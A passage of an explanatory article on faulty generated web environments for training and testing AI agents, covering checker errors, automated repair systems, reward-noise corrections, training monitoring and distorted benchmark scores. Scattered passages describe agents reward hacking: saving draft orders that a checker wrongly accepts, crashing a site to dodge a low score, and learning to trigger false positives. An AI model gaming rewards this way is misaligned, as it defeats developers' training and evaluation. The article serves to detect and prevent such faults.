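This line works when the quantity is 2. If an exploring agent types "two", JavaScript can't do the multiplication and sets the total to `NaN`, which stands for "not a number". Anything added to `NaN` is still `NaN`, so the total stays wrong even after the agent corrects the quantity, and the checkout may refuse the order. A test of the successful scenario would miss this bug because it would never enter "two". Unusual inputs like this also caused many of the bugs in Agent World Model.

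The worst faults outside a task's intended path are those that give a reward. For example, if opening the gift-card page saves a draft order and the checker accepts drafts, an agent can learn to open that page instead of buying a book. The fault then affects the learning signal, even though no task mentions gift cards.

Task-centric correctness is therefore a sound principle if it covers everything the agent is likely to do during training, but InfiniteWeb's tests cover much less. Developers could cover some of the rest with little work by also running each checker on attempts that should fail, such as, for the bookstore, doing nothing, buying the $35 atlas, or opening the checkout without placing an order. Testing for doing nothing would have exposed the bug in InfiniteWeb's newsletter checker, which gives 0.35 to an agent that does nothing.

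### Tests that share the code's mistaken assumption

A test can't reveal a misunderstanding if the test and the code are both based on it. InfiniteWeb reduces this risk by having GPT-5 write the tests from the tasks, the function descriptions and the catalogue, without showing it the finished code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models' tests catch more faults when the models write them before the code, which supports this choice.

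But the same model writes the tests and the code from the same descriptions. If GPT-5 misreads the wish-list task when it describes the function, the code will delete both copies of *Emma*, the test will check that both are gone, and the site will pass in the first round.

The repair loop can even introduce such a mistake. If GPT-5 writes correct code but an incorrect test, the test fails and the loop prompts GPT-5 to make it pass. Unless GPT-5 detects the error in the test, it will break the correct code.

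The checkers are more likely than the tests to share mistakes with the site's code. InfiniteWeb generates the checkers in a later stage, where it gives GPT-5 the code of the site's functions and instructs it to follow the data structures in that code. If the checkout function saves an order as a draft and never completes it, GPT-5 could easily write a checker that looks for a draft.

The best evidence that such mistakes are uncommon in InfiniteWeb is that people approved 95 of 100 sampled tasks together with their checkers. They could read each task themselves instead of relying on GPT-5's interpretation. The 95% confidence interval for the approval rate is about 89% to 98%.

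### Using the site in a browser

VeriEnv's coding agent has to open the site and use it, which can reveal faults that function tests miss. Chae and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of a real website and had it work through these steps:

1. It describes the site in writing, then builds the pages, the server code, the database and a small software library that gives programs access to the data.
2. It writes one script that starts the site and another that restores the original data, and runs the start script to make sure it works.
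3. It operates the site through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, and looks for features that don't work and differences from the screenshots.
4. It writes a report on each bug, with the steps that reproduce it, the expected and actual results, and a screenshot.
5. It fixes the bugs and uses the browser again to confirm the repairs.

On a copy of a shop's website, the agent found missing sections on the home page, incomplete text on information pages and a layout that differed between desktop and mobile screens. It also fixed a login fault that made the site lose track of the user between requests.

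The choice of coding tool made a large difference. The researchers used Cursor's command-line agent because two others, Anthropic's Claude CLI and the open-source OpenHands, often stopped before they had a working site or had written the software library. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and GLM-4.7-Flash, had trouble diagnosing faults in the pages. The researchers attribute this to weak image understanding, which limits how much a model can learn from screenshots.

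GPT-5.2 then writes 50 tasks for each site, each with a validation program. The program carries out the task through the software library, and its result becomes the answer that the checker expects. In the bookstore, the program for "Which book is cheapest?" might be:

```python
client = BookstoreClient()
client.search_books(sort="price_asc", limit=1)   # returns "Emma", $5
```

If the program runs and finds a book, the data contain an answer to the question. This check rules out tasks about books the shop doesn't sell. Running the program again after a reset also shows whether the answer has changed.

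But the validation program queries the database for the cheapest book, while the agent has to use the "Sort by price" menu. If the menu is broken, the program still succeeds. The earlier browser session may have revealed the broken menu, but it explored the site in general and didn't attempt each task. Faults missed in this way could explain some of the 10% of tasks that graduate students judged impossible even though the tasks had passed validation.

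The paper is also inconsistent about how many sites completed this process. It reports 149 completed sites with 7,400 tasks, but its failure analysis starts with 136 candidates, of which 97 passed. The agents trained on 97 sites, so 97 is the safer count of usable sites.

### Keeping tasks that an agent has completed

Another way to check a task is to have an agent complete it through the web pages. *WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) does this with recordings of real websites. The system records the traffic between the browser and a site while an agent attempts a task, then cuts off the network and replays the recording. It keeps the recording for training only if the agent can complete the task using the replay. This process produced 15,600 recorded environments.

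This test is demanding because a dead button or a missing page will usually make the agent fail. It also discards sound tasks that are too hard for the agent, Qwen3-VL-32B. The remaining tasks are reliable but relatively easy, so a stronger agent could learn less from them.

Kar and colleagues also had Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, generate about 2,800 new websites. The agent checked its own work, taking screenshots in a browser and revising each site until it judged that the site and its tasks worked and the layout had no errors.

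Their best agent's results give a rough idea of how well this worked. On 500 tasks from generated sites that it hadn't trained on, the agent succeeded on 70.6% at the first attempt and on 88.6% within eight attempts. A blocked task can't be completed in any number of attempts, so nearly nine in ten of these tasks should have been feasible. That estimate may be too high, because a language model judged the attempts and had eight chances per task to pass a failure by mistake. The model that judged attempts during training agreed with people in 88% of cases.

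### Repairing faults in order of dependency

Chenghao Zhang and colleagues use the most elaborate of these methods. Their system looks for all four classes of defect (structural, semantic, consistency and feasibility) and decides which to repair first:

1. An ordinary program checks that every page is reachable from the home page and every link has a target. It also checks that stored values have the right type and range, and that every field shown on a page exists in the database.
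2. Four GPT-4 inspectors look for defects that need more judgement, one for each class. When one of them finds a defect, it alerts those whose results might change. A missing page, for example, prompts the feasibility inspector to check the affected tasks again.
3. The system merges reports of the same defect. It accepts a defect if the inspectors' average confidence is high enough or if the defect is severe.
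4. It ranks the accepted defects and repairs the highest-ranking one that doesn't depend on an unrepaired defect.
5. It checks the neighbouring pages and the affected tasks again, then moves on to the next defect.

The ranking uses this score:

score = λ₁ × severity + λ₂ × log(1 + dependents) + λ₃ × scope − λ₄ × cost

The dependents are other defects that the system can't repair until it has repaired this one. The scope is the number of pages and tasks the defect affects, the cost estimates how complex the repair is, and the λs are fixed weights. The logarithm keeps a defect with very many dependents from dominating the ranking.

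The order of repairs matters because one can rely on another. When two pages show different prices for an atlas, the system copies the price in the database to both. If the database price is negative, this repair would spread the mistake, so the system has to correct the database first.

Fully repairing the shop with the $30 limit for a wireless mouse took four changes. The system added the missing cart page and linked it to the product and checkout pages, set the price to $24.99 everywhere, made the "Add to cart" button update the stored cart, and added an action that marks the order as placed. An agent could then go from the home page through search results, product page, cart and checkout to a confirmation.

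Across all 500 sites, the average number of defects fell from 12.4 to 3.3, and the number that blocked tasks fell from 4.9 to 0.7. The share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 94.8%. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which brought the share to 90.7%.

The final figure is probably a few points too high, because the search that produced it also guided the repairs. The separately written search program found 92.9% of a sample of tasks feasible, and the researchers themselves could complete 91.7% of the tasks they replayed. These are still large improvements, since about half of the tasks had been impossible before the repairs. According to the description of the method, repairs continue until every task has a working route, but about one task in 20 had none at the end, so the system must have stopped early on some sites.

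The researchers compared their system with simpler ones that started from the same sites. AutoGen, in the table below, is a general framework in which several language models work together:

| Method | Defects per site | Feasible tasks | Human success | Tokens per site | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% | – | – |
| Simple rules | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% | 0 | 0.5 |
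| One GPT-4 inspector | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% | 41,800 | 12 |
| Majority vote of five inspections | 5.8 | 79.6% | 69.1% | 207,400 | 35 |
| AutoGen | 5.1 | 88.7% | 89.2% | 154,200 | 28 |
| Full system | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 116,400 | 18 |

Asking the same question five times used the most tokens but left far more tasks blocked than the full system. A reduced version of the system, limited to about as many tokens as the single inspector used, made 87.4% of tasks feasible, while the single inspector made 70.4% feasible. How the inspectors divide and coordinate the work evidently matters more than how much text they process.

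Repairs can also do damage. In an audit of 80 sites, 8.9% of the single inspector's repairs changed something that wasn't broken, compared with 2.7% for the full system. About one in 11 of the full system's repairs of real defects either failed or created another critical defect. This is a good reason to check a site again after each repair.

### The fall in human success after simple repairs

The table also contains the fall in human success, from 36.9% to 27.2% after the simple repairs, that Chenghao Zhang and colleagues leave unexplained.

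Bad repairs are one possible cause. Only 71.8% of the repairs based on simple rules removed the defect without creating another critical one. For example, a rule might point a dead checkout link to a new, empty page. The link would then pass the check, but a customer would waste time on the page and might give up.

Other evidence from the same study makes this explanation doubtful. When the researchers replayed tasks themselves, they could complete 44.8% on unrepaired sites and 49.6% after the simple repairs. The human success figure for the sites that AutoGen repaired is also odd, because people reportedly succeeded on 89.2% of tasks, although the search had found only 88.7% feasible and the researchers could replay only 84.8%. Different samples of tasks could account for both problems. The paper gives no confidence intervals for human success, so the replays are better evidence, and they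 suggest that simple rules help a little.

In the audit, 96% of the defects the rules reported were real, but the rules found only 39% of all defects. They cost almost nothing to run, so it makes sense to use them first and then have a language model look for the remaining defects.

### Cost and time per site

The four systems report their costs differently, and three of the costs include writing the site as well as checking it:

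| System | Models | Cost per site | Time per site | After checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | GPT-5 | $0.57 | – | 11.5–14% of tasks blocked |
| InfiniteWeb | GPT-5 | $1.93 | about 20 minutes (median) | 95% of tasks and checkers sound |
| VeriEnv | GPT-5.2 | $3.60 | 83.5 minutes (mean) | 90% of tasks executable, 76% of checkers correct |
| Chenghao Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4 inspectors, unnamed generator | 116,400 tokens, repair only | 18 minutes, repair only | 94.8% of tasks feasible |

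VeriEnv looks expensive per site, but each site comes with about 50 tasks, compared with eight to ten for InfiniteWeb. That makes VeriEnv's cost about 7 cents per task and InfiniteWeb's about 20 cents. Failed sites raise VeriEnv's real cost. If the 39 failures cost as much as the 97 successes, each usable site cost

$3.60 × 136 / 97 ≈ $5.05

or about 10 cents per task. A developer would also have to discard or correct the tasks with faulty checkers.

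The token figure for Chenghao Zhang and colleagues' system is uncertain. At 116,400 tokens per site, checking and repairing 500 sites would take about 58 million tokens, but elsewhere the paper gives a total of about 18 million for generating, checking and repairing all its sites. Even 116,400 tokens per site would cost at most $0.58 at the batch price Ziyun Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-5, $5 per million output tokens, though GPT-4's price was different.

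Developers can build and check many sites at once, so time is a smaller obstacle than it appears from the table. InfiniteWeb produced 600 sites in about 125 minutes, 6.9% of the total training time.

These costs are tiny compared with Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per training task, so developers can afford to combine several methods. For example, they can test the functions first and then have a browser agent attempt every task.

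## Training despite the faults that remain

Even in the best of these systems, about one task in 20 was still blocked or wrongly scored after repair. Developers can limit the damage during training by scoring rollouts more carefully, choosing which tasks to keep, and watching for faults that appear later.

### Combining a program with a language model

Agent World Model's checker works in three steps:

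1. A program that GPT-5 wrote for the task compares the database before and after the rollout and lists the relevant changes, such as a new order.
2. GPT-5 reads this list together with the record of the agent's actions and the criteria for success and failure.
3. It returns one of four labels: "Completed", "Partially Completed", "Agent Error" or "Environment Error".

Suppose the bookstore's server times out after an agent correctly clicks the checkout button. The database contains no new order, so the program alone would mark the agent's attempt as a failure. GPT-5 can detect the timeout in the record and return "Environment Error".

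Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues present this label as a protection against imperfect environments, but the only protection is that a server error doesn't incur the −1 penalty for a badly formed function call. Their published formula gives a reward of 1 for "Completed", 0.1 for "Partially Completed" and 0 otherwise, so a timeout scores the same as buying the wrong book.

With GRPO, a score of 0 is very different from leaving the rollout out of the update. Suppose four of eight agents buy a suitable book, two buy the $35 atlas, and two make the right choices but run into a timeout:

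| Treatment of the timeouts | Advantage of correct purchases | Advantage of wrong purchases | Advantage of timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Leave them out | +0.71 | −1.41 | no update |

If the timeouts score 0, training discourages the same clicks that it encourages in the successful rollouts.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a stricter rule. If the reward of any rollout is unknown, the whole group stays out of the update. This can waste a lot of data. If 4% of rollouts fail at random, roughly Agent World Model's rate of environment errors, the share of groups of eight with at least one such failure is

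1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.28

One advantage of scoring environment errors as 0 is that it teaches the agent to avoid the actions that cause them. In Agent World Model, the agent's actions caused most of these errors. If training ignored every crash, an agent that was about to fail could avoid a low score by crashing the shop. Leaving rollouts out therefore makes most sense for faults the agent couldn't have caused, such as a server that never started. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) similarly separates failed repairs from rollouts that were never able to run properly.

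### How well the combined checker worked

Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues trained agents with three versions of the checker and tested them on the same three benchmarks as before. The table gives overall scores in per cent:

| Benchmark and model size | Language model only | Program only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
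| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

The combined checker gave the best result in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. The researchers write that the language model alone performed worst, but it beat the program alone, which gave no partial credit, in six of the nine.

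A language model doesn't always give the same verdict twice. To measure this, the researchers had three models judge each of 100 rollouts five times. They counted a rollout as flipped if at least one of the five verdicts would have led to a different reward from the majority's. The flip rate was 9.2% for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for Qwen3.5-122B.

These figures overstate the noise in a single reward, since one differing verdict out of five is enough to count as a flip. Any two of GPT-5.1's verdicts agreed 95.5% of the time. The flip rate also doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that makes the same mistake all five times has a flip rate of zero, and an agent can learn to exploit that kind of mistake. The test left out GPT-5, which judged rollouts during training.

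The judge cost about $1.80 per training step, or roughly $170 for a full 96-step run. Developers can save money by consulting a model only when the program rejects a rollout. Gupta and Joshi describe a system for mathematics, TinyV, that does this with a small model. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. In a bookstore, such a system could approve a correct purchase that the program had wrongly rejected, but it wouldn't catch a draft order that the program had wrongly accepted.

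### When partial credit helps

Partial credit is most useful when an agent rarely finishes its tasks. When Ziyun Zhang and colleagues had an agent attempt each of 4,000 InfiniteWeb tasks four times, partial credit raised the share of tasks that gave GRPO a learning signal from about 4% (174 tasks) to 19% (767). This doesn't show whether the signal was correct, since a task counts even if its scores differ only because of a mistake in the checker.

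Partial credit can make a task useful for training even when a bug prevents the agent from finishing it. Suppose the bookstore's checkout button doesn't work, and the checker awards a quarter of a point for each of the four steps. In two of eight rollouts, the agent puts a cheap book in the cart and scores 0.75, while in the other six it stops at the book's product page and scores 0.5. The two better rollouts get an advantage of +1.73, so the agent learns to add the book to the cart.

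But partial credit can also make a harmless mistake in the checker harmful. Suppose all eight agents buy a suitable book on a working site, four through the search box and four through the category menu. A 0-or-1 reward gives them all 1, so these attempts don't change the model. If the partial-credit checker requires a search, the four that used the menu get only 0.75. GRPO turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1, and training discourages a good way to shop. If the same condition appears in many tasks, the mistake affects all of them.

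The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on training a coding agent, describes a safer design. The agent earns the main score only by passing every test. Only failed rollouts can earn credit for progress, which depends on finding the relevant files and passing some of the tests. A bookstore checker could similarly give full reward for any correct order, however the agent found the book, and check the intermediate steps only if there was no correct order.

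### Dropping tasks that no rollout solves

Some training programs discard every group in which all rollouts get the same score. With GRPO this loses nothing at the time, because such a group gives no learning signal. Removing the task permanently is riskier, since a task that no rollout solves may be blocked by a bug or just hard.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a programming problem on which all eight rollouts failed. Five hit the length limit, four of those without running any code, and the other three settled on a program with faulty logic. These look like the agent's own mistakes, but a standard filter would discard the group just as it would one from a shop environment whose checkout button doesn't work.

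A reference solver, usually a stronger model that attempts the same tasks, can help tell blocked tasks from hard ones. Suppose 12 of a developer's 100 bookstore tasks are blocked. The agent never solves 26 tasks, which are the 12 blocked ones and 14 that are sound but hard.

- If the developer drops all 26, the 14 hard tasks are lost, although the agent could have learned from them later.
- Suppose the solver completes each hard task 30% of the time. With one attempt per task, it rescues about four of the 14.
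- With eight attempts, its chance of solving each hard task at least once is 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94, so it rescues about 13.
- If the checker also passes 2% of failed attempts, each blocked task has a 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15 chance of passing at least once. About two of the 12 blocked tasks then return to the training set.

Those two are the worst tasks to keep, because an agent can earn a reward on them only through a false positive. A person should look at the solver's successful rollouts before accepting the tasks.

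The choice of solver also matters. GPT-5.1 solved 36.1% of Agent World Model's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.6%, and at least one of them solved about 68%. Filtering with GPT-5.1 alone would have discarded nearly half of the tasks that at least one of them could solve. It is safer to set unsolved tasks aside and retry them when the agent has improved.

### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach is to leave the wrong rewards in place and adjust the training calculation. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward r with

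r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the checker's false positive and false negative rates and the denominator is J. In the earlier example of a bookstore checker that fails 30% of correct purchases and passes 10% of incorrect ones, J is 0.6. A pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes −0.17. The average corrected rewards are then

correct purchase: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.17) ≈ 1

incorrect purchase: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.17) ≈ 0

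which are the rewards an accurate checker would give. Individual rewards can still be wrong, and an agent that buys the atlas and passes now gets 1.5.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant shift or change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by √Z, an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate rewards would have had:

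Z = Var(r̂) − [m × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − m) × FPR × (1 − FPR)] / J²

Here Var(r̂) is the variance of the corrected rewards and m is their mean. The subtracted term removes the extra variance that the checker's errors cause. If half of the purchases are correct, Var(r̂) is about 0.67 and the subtracted term is about 0.42, so Z = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect purchases rises from 1.22 without the correction to 2, its value with an accurate checker.

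The method assumes that the true reward is either 0 or 1, that J is positive, and that for a given task the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout was correct. The developer also has to know the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated one pair of rates for all questions by setting aside a fifth of the training data, corrupting half of the answers in it, and counting the checker's mistakes. For a set of school mathematics problems, this gave 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers, and they calculated that the estimate of J could still be off by around 20%.

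With real reward models as checkers, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy in mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2% in the best case. The gains in programming were only 0.1 and 1.5 points. The researchers also tested the corrected rewards with the ordinary standard deviation, which by their own argument should train the model exactly as uncorrected GRPO does. In one comparison, this version reached 72.8% and uncorrected GRPO reached 76.5%. Because methods that should be equivalent differed by 3.7 points, an improvement of two or three points could be chance and is weak evidence that the correction helps.

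Most website bugs are systematic, so they don't fit these assumptions. Their error rates can also change as the agent learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them.

Suppose the bookstore agent learns to stop at a draft order, and the checker's false positive rate rises from 10% to 80%. J is now 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training favours incorrect rollouts. A correction that still uses the old rates doesn't reverse this.

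Gupta and Joshi also describe a method by Xin-Qiang Cai and co-authors that needs only the false negative rate. It updates its estimate of that rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the trained model scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. But when the reference answers repeated the model's own mistakes, the method failed even with the true error rates. Neither correction has been tried against the error that most needs correcting, a false positive that the agent can learn to trigger.

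### Monitoring during training

Developers can easily mistake a fault in the environment for a problem with the learning algorithm. While training KAT-Coder-V2, the previous version of the coding agent mentioned above, its developers saw crashes and slow improvement and spent considerable effort adjusting the algorithm. They then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained a failure of the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent runs code. Overloaded disks had caused timeouts that ruined 6 to 7% of rollouts, and incorrect settings had corrupted the checker's results in another 6 to 7%.

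After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2% and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The report doesn't include a controlled comparison, so other changes may have helped, but the result is a good reason to inspect rollouts before changing the algorithm.

The simplest form of monitoring is to read a random sample of high-reward rollouts and confirm that the agent really completed the task. If 5% of rewards are undeserved, a sample of 60 has a

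1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one. Developers should repeat this check because the agent may discover a new trick at any time. They should also read some rollouts that scored 0, since high-reward rollouts can't reveal false negatives.

The checker's verdict can be as misleading as that of the small model Plesner and colleagues used, so the reader should not rely on it. Another model can do some of the reading. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, an auditing agent with no information about the judge identified all six runs in which reward hacking had occurred.

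Logs can reveal faults that affect many rollouts. The training system in *Rufus-Air* (2026) records why each rollout ended, separating completed tasks from execution failures and exhausted budgets. Developers should keep these records separately for each site, because an average error rate of 4% could hide a site where every rollout crashes. They should also track how many groups contain only rollouts with the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a model with no differences to learn from stops improving while the run still looks healthy. An automatic stop can limit the waste from an outage. *Roller* (2026), a tool for collecting rollouts, starts no new ones after ten consecutive errors.

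Developers can also replay known solutions. *CoArena* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's failed attempts into new environments. It accepts an environment only if the original failure happens again and the checker passes a reference solution. Repeating these checks during training would also reveal faults that develop later. In the bookstore, a stored sequence of clicks that buys a $15 paperback should score 1, and a rollout in which the agent does nothing after the next reset should score 0. If the second rollout scores 1, the old order has probably survived the reset.

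Finding a fault early matters because repairing the checker may not undo what the agent has learned. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when an accurate checker was used at every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required an accurate checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the words that had been wrongly rewarded. A developer who discovers such a habit late may need to return to a copy of the agent saved before the habit developed.

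## What faulty environments do to evaluation scores

Developers also use environments to test agents. A finished agent attempts a set of tasks, and the developer reports the share that it passes. A fault in the environment can make this score wrong, though it can't teach the agent bad habits, because the agent doesn't learn from the test. Other people use the score to choose between agents or to judge how fast the field is progressing.

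### The score as a formula

The expected score depends on four quantities:

- f, the share of tasks that are feasible;
- s, the share of feasible tasks that the agent really completes;
- n, the checker's false negative rate;
- p, the checker's false positive rate.

score = f × [s(1 − n) + (1 − s)p] + (1 − f)p

The part in square brackets covers the feasible tasks. The agent passes one if it completes the task and the checker accepts the result, or if it fails and the checker wrongly accepts the result, which is a false positive. The last part covers the blocked tasks, which the agent can pass only through a false positive.

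On the unrepaired sites that Chenghao Zhang and colleagues studied, f was 0.486. An agent that completes 80% of feasible tasks there, with a perfect checker, scores

0.486 × 0.8 ≈ 0.39

It appears to fail three tasks in five, although it fails only one in five of those it could have completed.

The formula simplifies to

score = p + f × s × J

where J = 1 − n − p, the same quantity that determines the direction of learning under random errors. The gap between two agents therefore shrinks by the factor f × J. Suppose agent A completes 80% of feasible tasks and agent B completes 60%:

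| Environment | f | n | p | Agent A | Agent B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| About half of the tasks blocked | 0.486 | 0 | 0 | 39% | 29% | 10 |
| Checker errors only | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 58% | 46% | 12 |
| Both | 0.486 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33% | 27% | 6 |

A 20-point gap between two runs of 165 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a six-point gap easily could be. A developer using the last environment might therefore conclude that the two agents are equally good.

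### Faults that change the ranking

If f, n and p are the same for both agents and J is positive, the better agent still has the higher expected score. For the ranking to reverse, the faults have to affect one agent more than the other. This can happen even with a perfect checker. Suppose a bookstore test has 50 search tasks and 50 purchases, and the checkout stops working:

| Agent | Searches completed | Purchases completed | Score on the working site | Score with a broken checkout |
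|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 70% | 30% |
| B | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 40% |

Checker errors can also be unevenly distributed. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the runs that the automatic checker had marked as failures on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They tested four versions of a GPT 5.5 agent. All four kept structured notes on their progress, and two also received written directions for the sites that did not include the answers.

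| Version | Step limit | Passed by the checker | Passed after review | Real successes the checker missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 15 | 49 | 58 | 16% |
| Notes and directions | 15 | 49 | 61 | 20% |
| Notes | 25 | 43 | 57 | 25% |
| Notes and directions | 25 | 51 | 63 | 19% |

The checker counted six fewer completed tasks when the first version was given ten more steps. After review, the difference was one task. The checker had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, missed changes the agent had made, and failed runs in which the agent got the right result but ended with an incompatible action. It might have missed more successes under the longer limit because the agent had more time to do something unnecessary after finishing.

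The reviewers looked only at failures, so their corrections could only raise a score. Any undeserved passes remain in the corrected figures.

Data left over from earlier runs can cause an agent to pass a task it should have failed. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) compares ways of presenting web pages to agents. Its audit found six successes that were due to leftover site data, and counting them as failures reversed one of the study's verdicts.

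Correcting a faulty environment often changes the scores much more than the ranking. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives results for four methods on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with and without flawed tasks. The published scores imply that 10 of 115 tasks were flawed. Without the flawed tasks, all four methods scored about three to five points higher. Their order stayed the same, except that the bottom two, which had been 0.7 points apart, tied.

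### Hard tasks and broken tasks

A score of 40% could come from an agent that completes 40% of the tasks on a site with no bugs, or from one that completes 80% of the possible tasks on a site where half of the tasks are impossible. Researchers who generate environments tend to prefer the first explanation, because difficult tasks are a selling point.

Ziyun Zhang and colleagues describe InfiniteWeb as "markedly more challenging" than OSWorld because two agents scored much lower on it:

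| Agent | OSWorld | InfiniteWeb | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 7.4% | 0.30 |
| Agent S2 | 27.3% | 14.1% | 0.52 |

If InfiniteWeb's tasks were as hard as OSWorld's but some were impossible to complete, both agents' scores should have fallen by the same proportion. Instead, UI-TARS's score implies that 30% of the tasks were feasible, while Agent S2's implies 52%. Blocked tasks alone therefore explain the results poorly, but this is a rough test because the two benchmarks also measure different skills, and an agent could be worse at using websites than desktop programs.

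The researchers' own quality check also supports them, since reviewers rejected only five of 100 sampled tasks, far too few to explain scores of 7% and 14%. But the reviewers judged whether each task was executable, and the paper doesn't report a human success rate. A rate of 90% would have been more convincing. Successful runs took only one or two more steps than on OSWorld, which is weak evidence of difficulty.

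The evidence from Agent World Model is less clear. Of the tasks that needed 11 or more function calls, 69% were solved by neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the tasks are genuinely challenging. But their estimate that 11.5% to 14% of tasks are blocked is an average over all tasks, and this hardest group makes up only 17.7% of them. In principle, nearly all of the blocked tasks could be in that group. The same two models also inspected the tasks, so a task that both misread could pass inspection and then go unsolved.

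The step limit is a third possible explanation. Agents had at most 20 steps, and tasks in the hardest group took 17.9 on average. Claude ran out of steps on 13.7% of all tasks, and its failures in the hardest group made up slightly less, about 12% of all tasks. The limit could therefore account for most of those failures, in which case the tasks were neither broken nor necessarily very difficult. Rerunning them with 40 steps would be an easy way to check.

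One confirmed success proves that a task is feasible, but failures are harder to interpret. The most reliable approach is to read the tasks that every agent failed. *WebChoreArena* (2025) did this for WebArena, leaving out the map site. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed the same 229 of the remaining 684 tasks. More than half of these seemingly hardest tasks, about 134, had faults: 75 had annotation errors, such as a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous instruction, and 59 had problems with the checker.

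This share grows as agents improve. Among the tasks that an agent fails, with a perfect checker, the share that are blocked is

(1 − f) / (1 − f × s)

If 20% of tasks are blocked and the agent completes half of the others, a third of its failures are on blocked tasks. If it completes 95% of the others, that share rises to 83%. A benchmark can therefore measure weak agents reasonably well but be nearly useless for strong ones.

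Where runs fail can also help distinguish a broken environment from a hard task. If ten agents all stop at the same button in the bookstore's checkout, the button is probably broken, but if they get lost in different places, the task is probably hard. Gan and colleagues looked for the first serious mistake in each of the 102 runs that their best version of GPT 5.5 really failed. They often found endless scrolling, premature answers and half-completed forms, which are the agent's mistakes. They also divided tasks into subgoals and recorded which ones each action completed, so they could distinguish an agent that never found the right page from one that completed nearly the whole task.

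High scores on generated tasks need checking as well. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026), an agent passed 86% of generated retail tasks for τ²-bench but only 42% of handwritten ones. The generated tasks may be easier, but the grading is also doubtful. A language model and a program agreed on 74% of the 99 runs that both graded. Because both passed most runs, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.09.

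### When an agent tests the site

WebGen-Bench has the opposite problem. It counts the testing agent's failures against the site, but the agent may have overlooked a working button.

Ignoring partial credit, the site's score is

score = w × a + (1 − w) × b

where w is the share of tested features that work, a is the share of working features that the agent passes, and b is the share of broken features that it passes. If the agent passes 92% of working features and no broken ones, InfiniteWeb's 85.6% would mean that 93% of the tested features work. The agent usually agreed with human testers, but this doesn't show how many of the disagreements were unfair to the site.

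The comparison between tools is more reliable than the absolute scores because the same agent tests every tool's sites. It can still favour a tool whose pages suit the agent, for instance because the buttons are large and clearly labelled. InfiniteWeb beat Codex by 4.4 points, a statistically significant difference over three runs. The significance test accounts for variation between runs but not for a bias that recurs in every run. Having people repeat the failed tests on both tools' sites would reveal such a bias.

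If a web agent is also used to filter the generated tasks, its score on the remaining tasks will overstate its ability.

### Repairs to established benchmarks

Hand-built benchmarks contain such mistakes too, and several groups have had to correct WebArena's. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, reports changing 71 tasks with wrong labels, some due to typing errors and others to serious contradictions. It also found that data left by earlier runs could affect later tasks.

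Resets are a practical obstacle because they take time. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that resetting VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, between tasks increased the time for a full run from 68 hours to more than 90. Running tasks in parallel on separate copies reduced the time to about 12 hours. Some VisualWebArena tasks were also impossible to complete as written because no item met the user's conditions.

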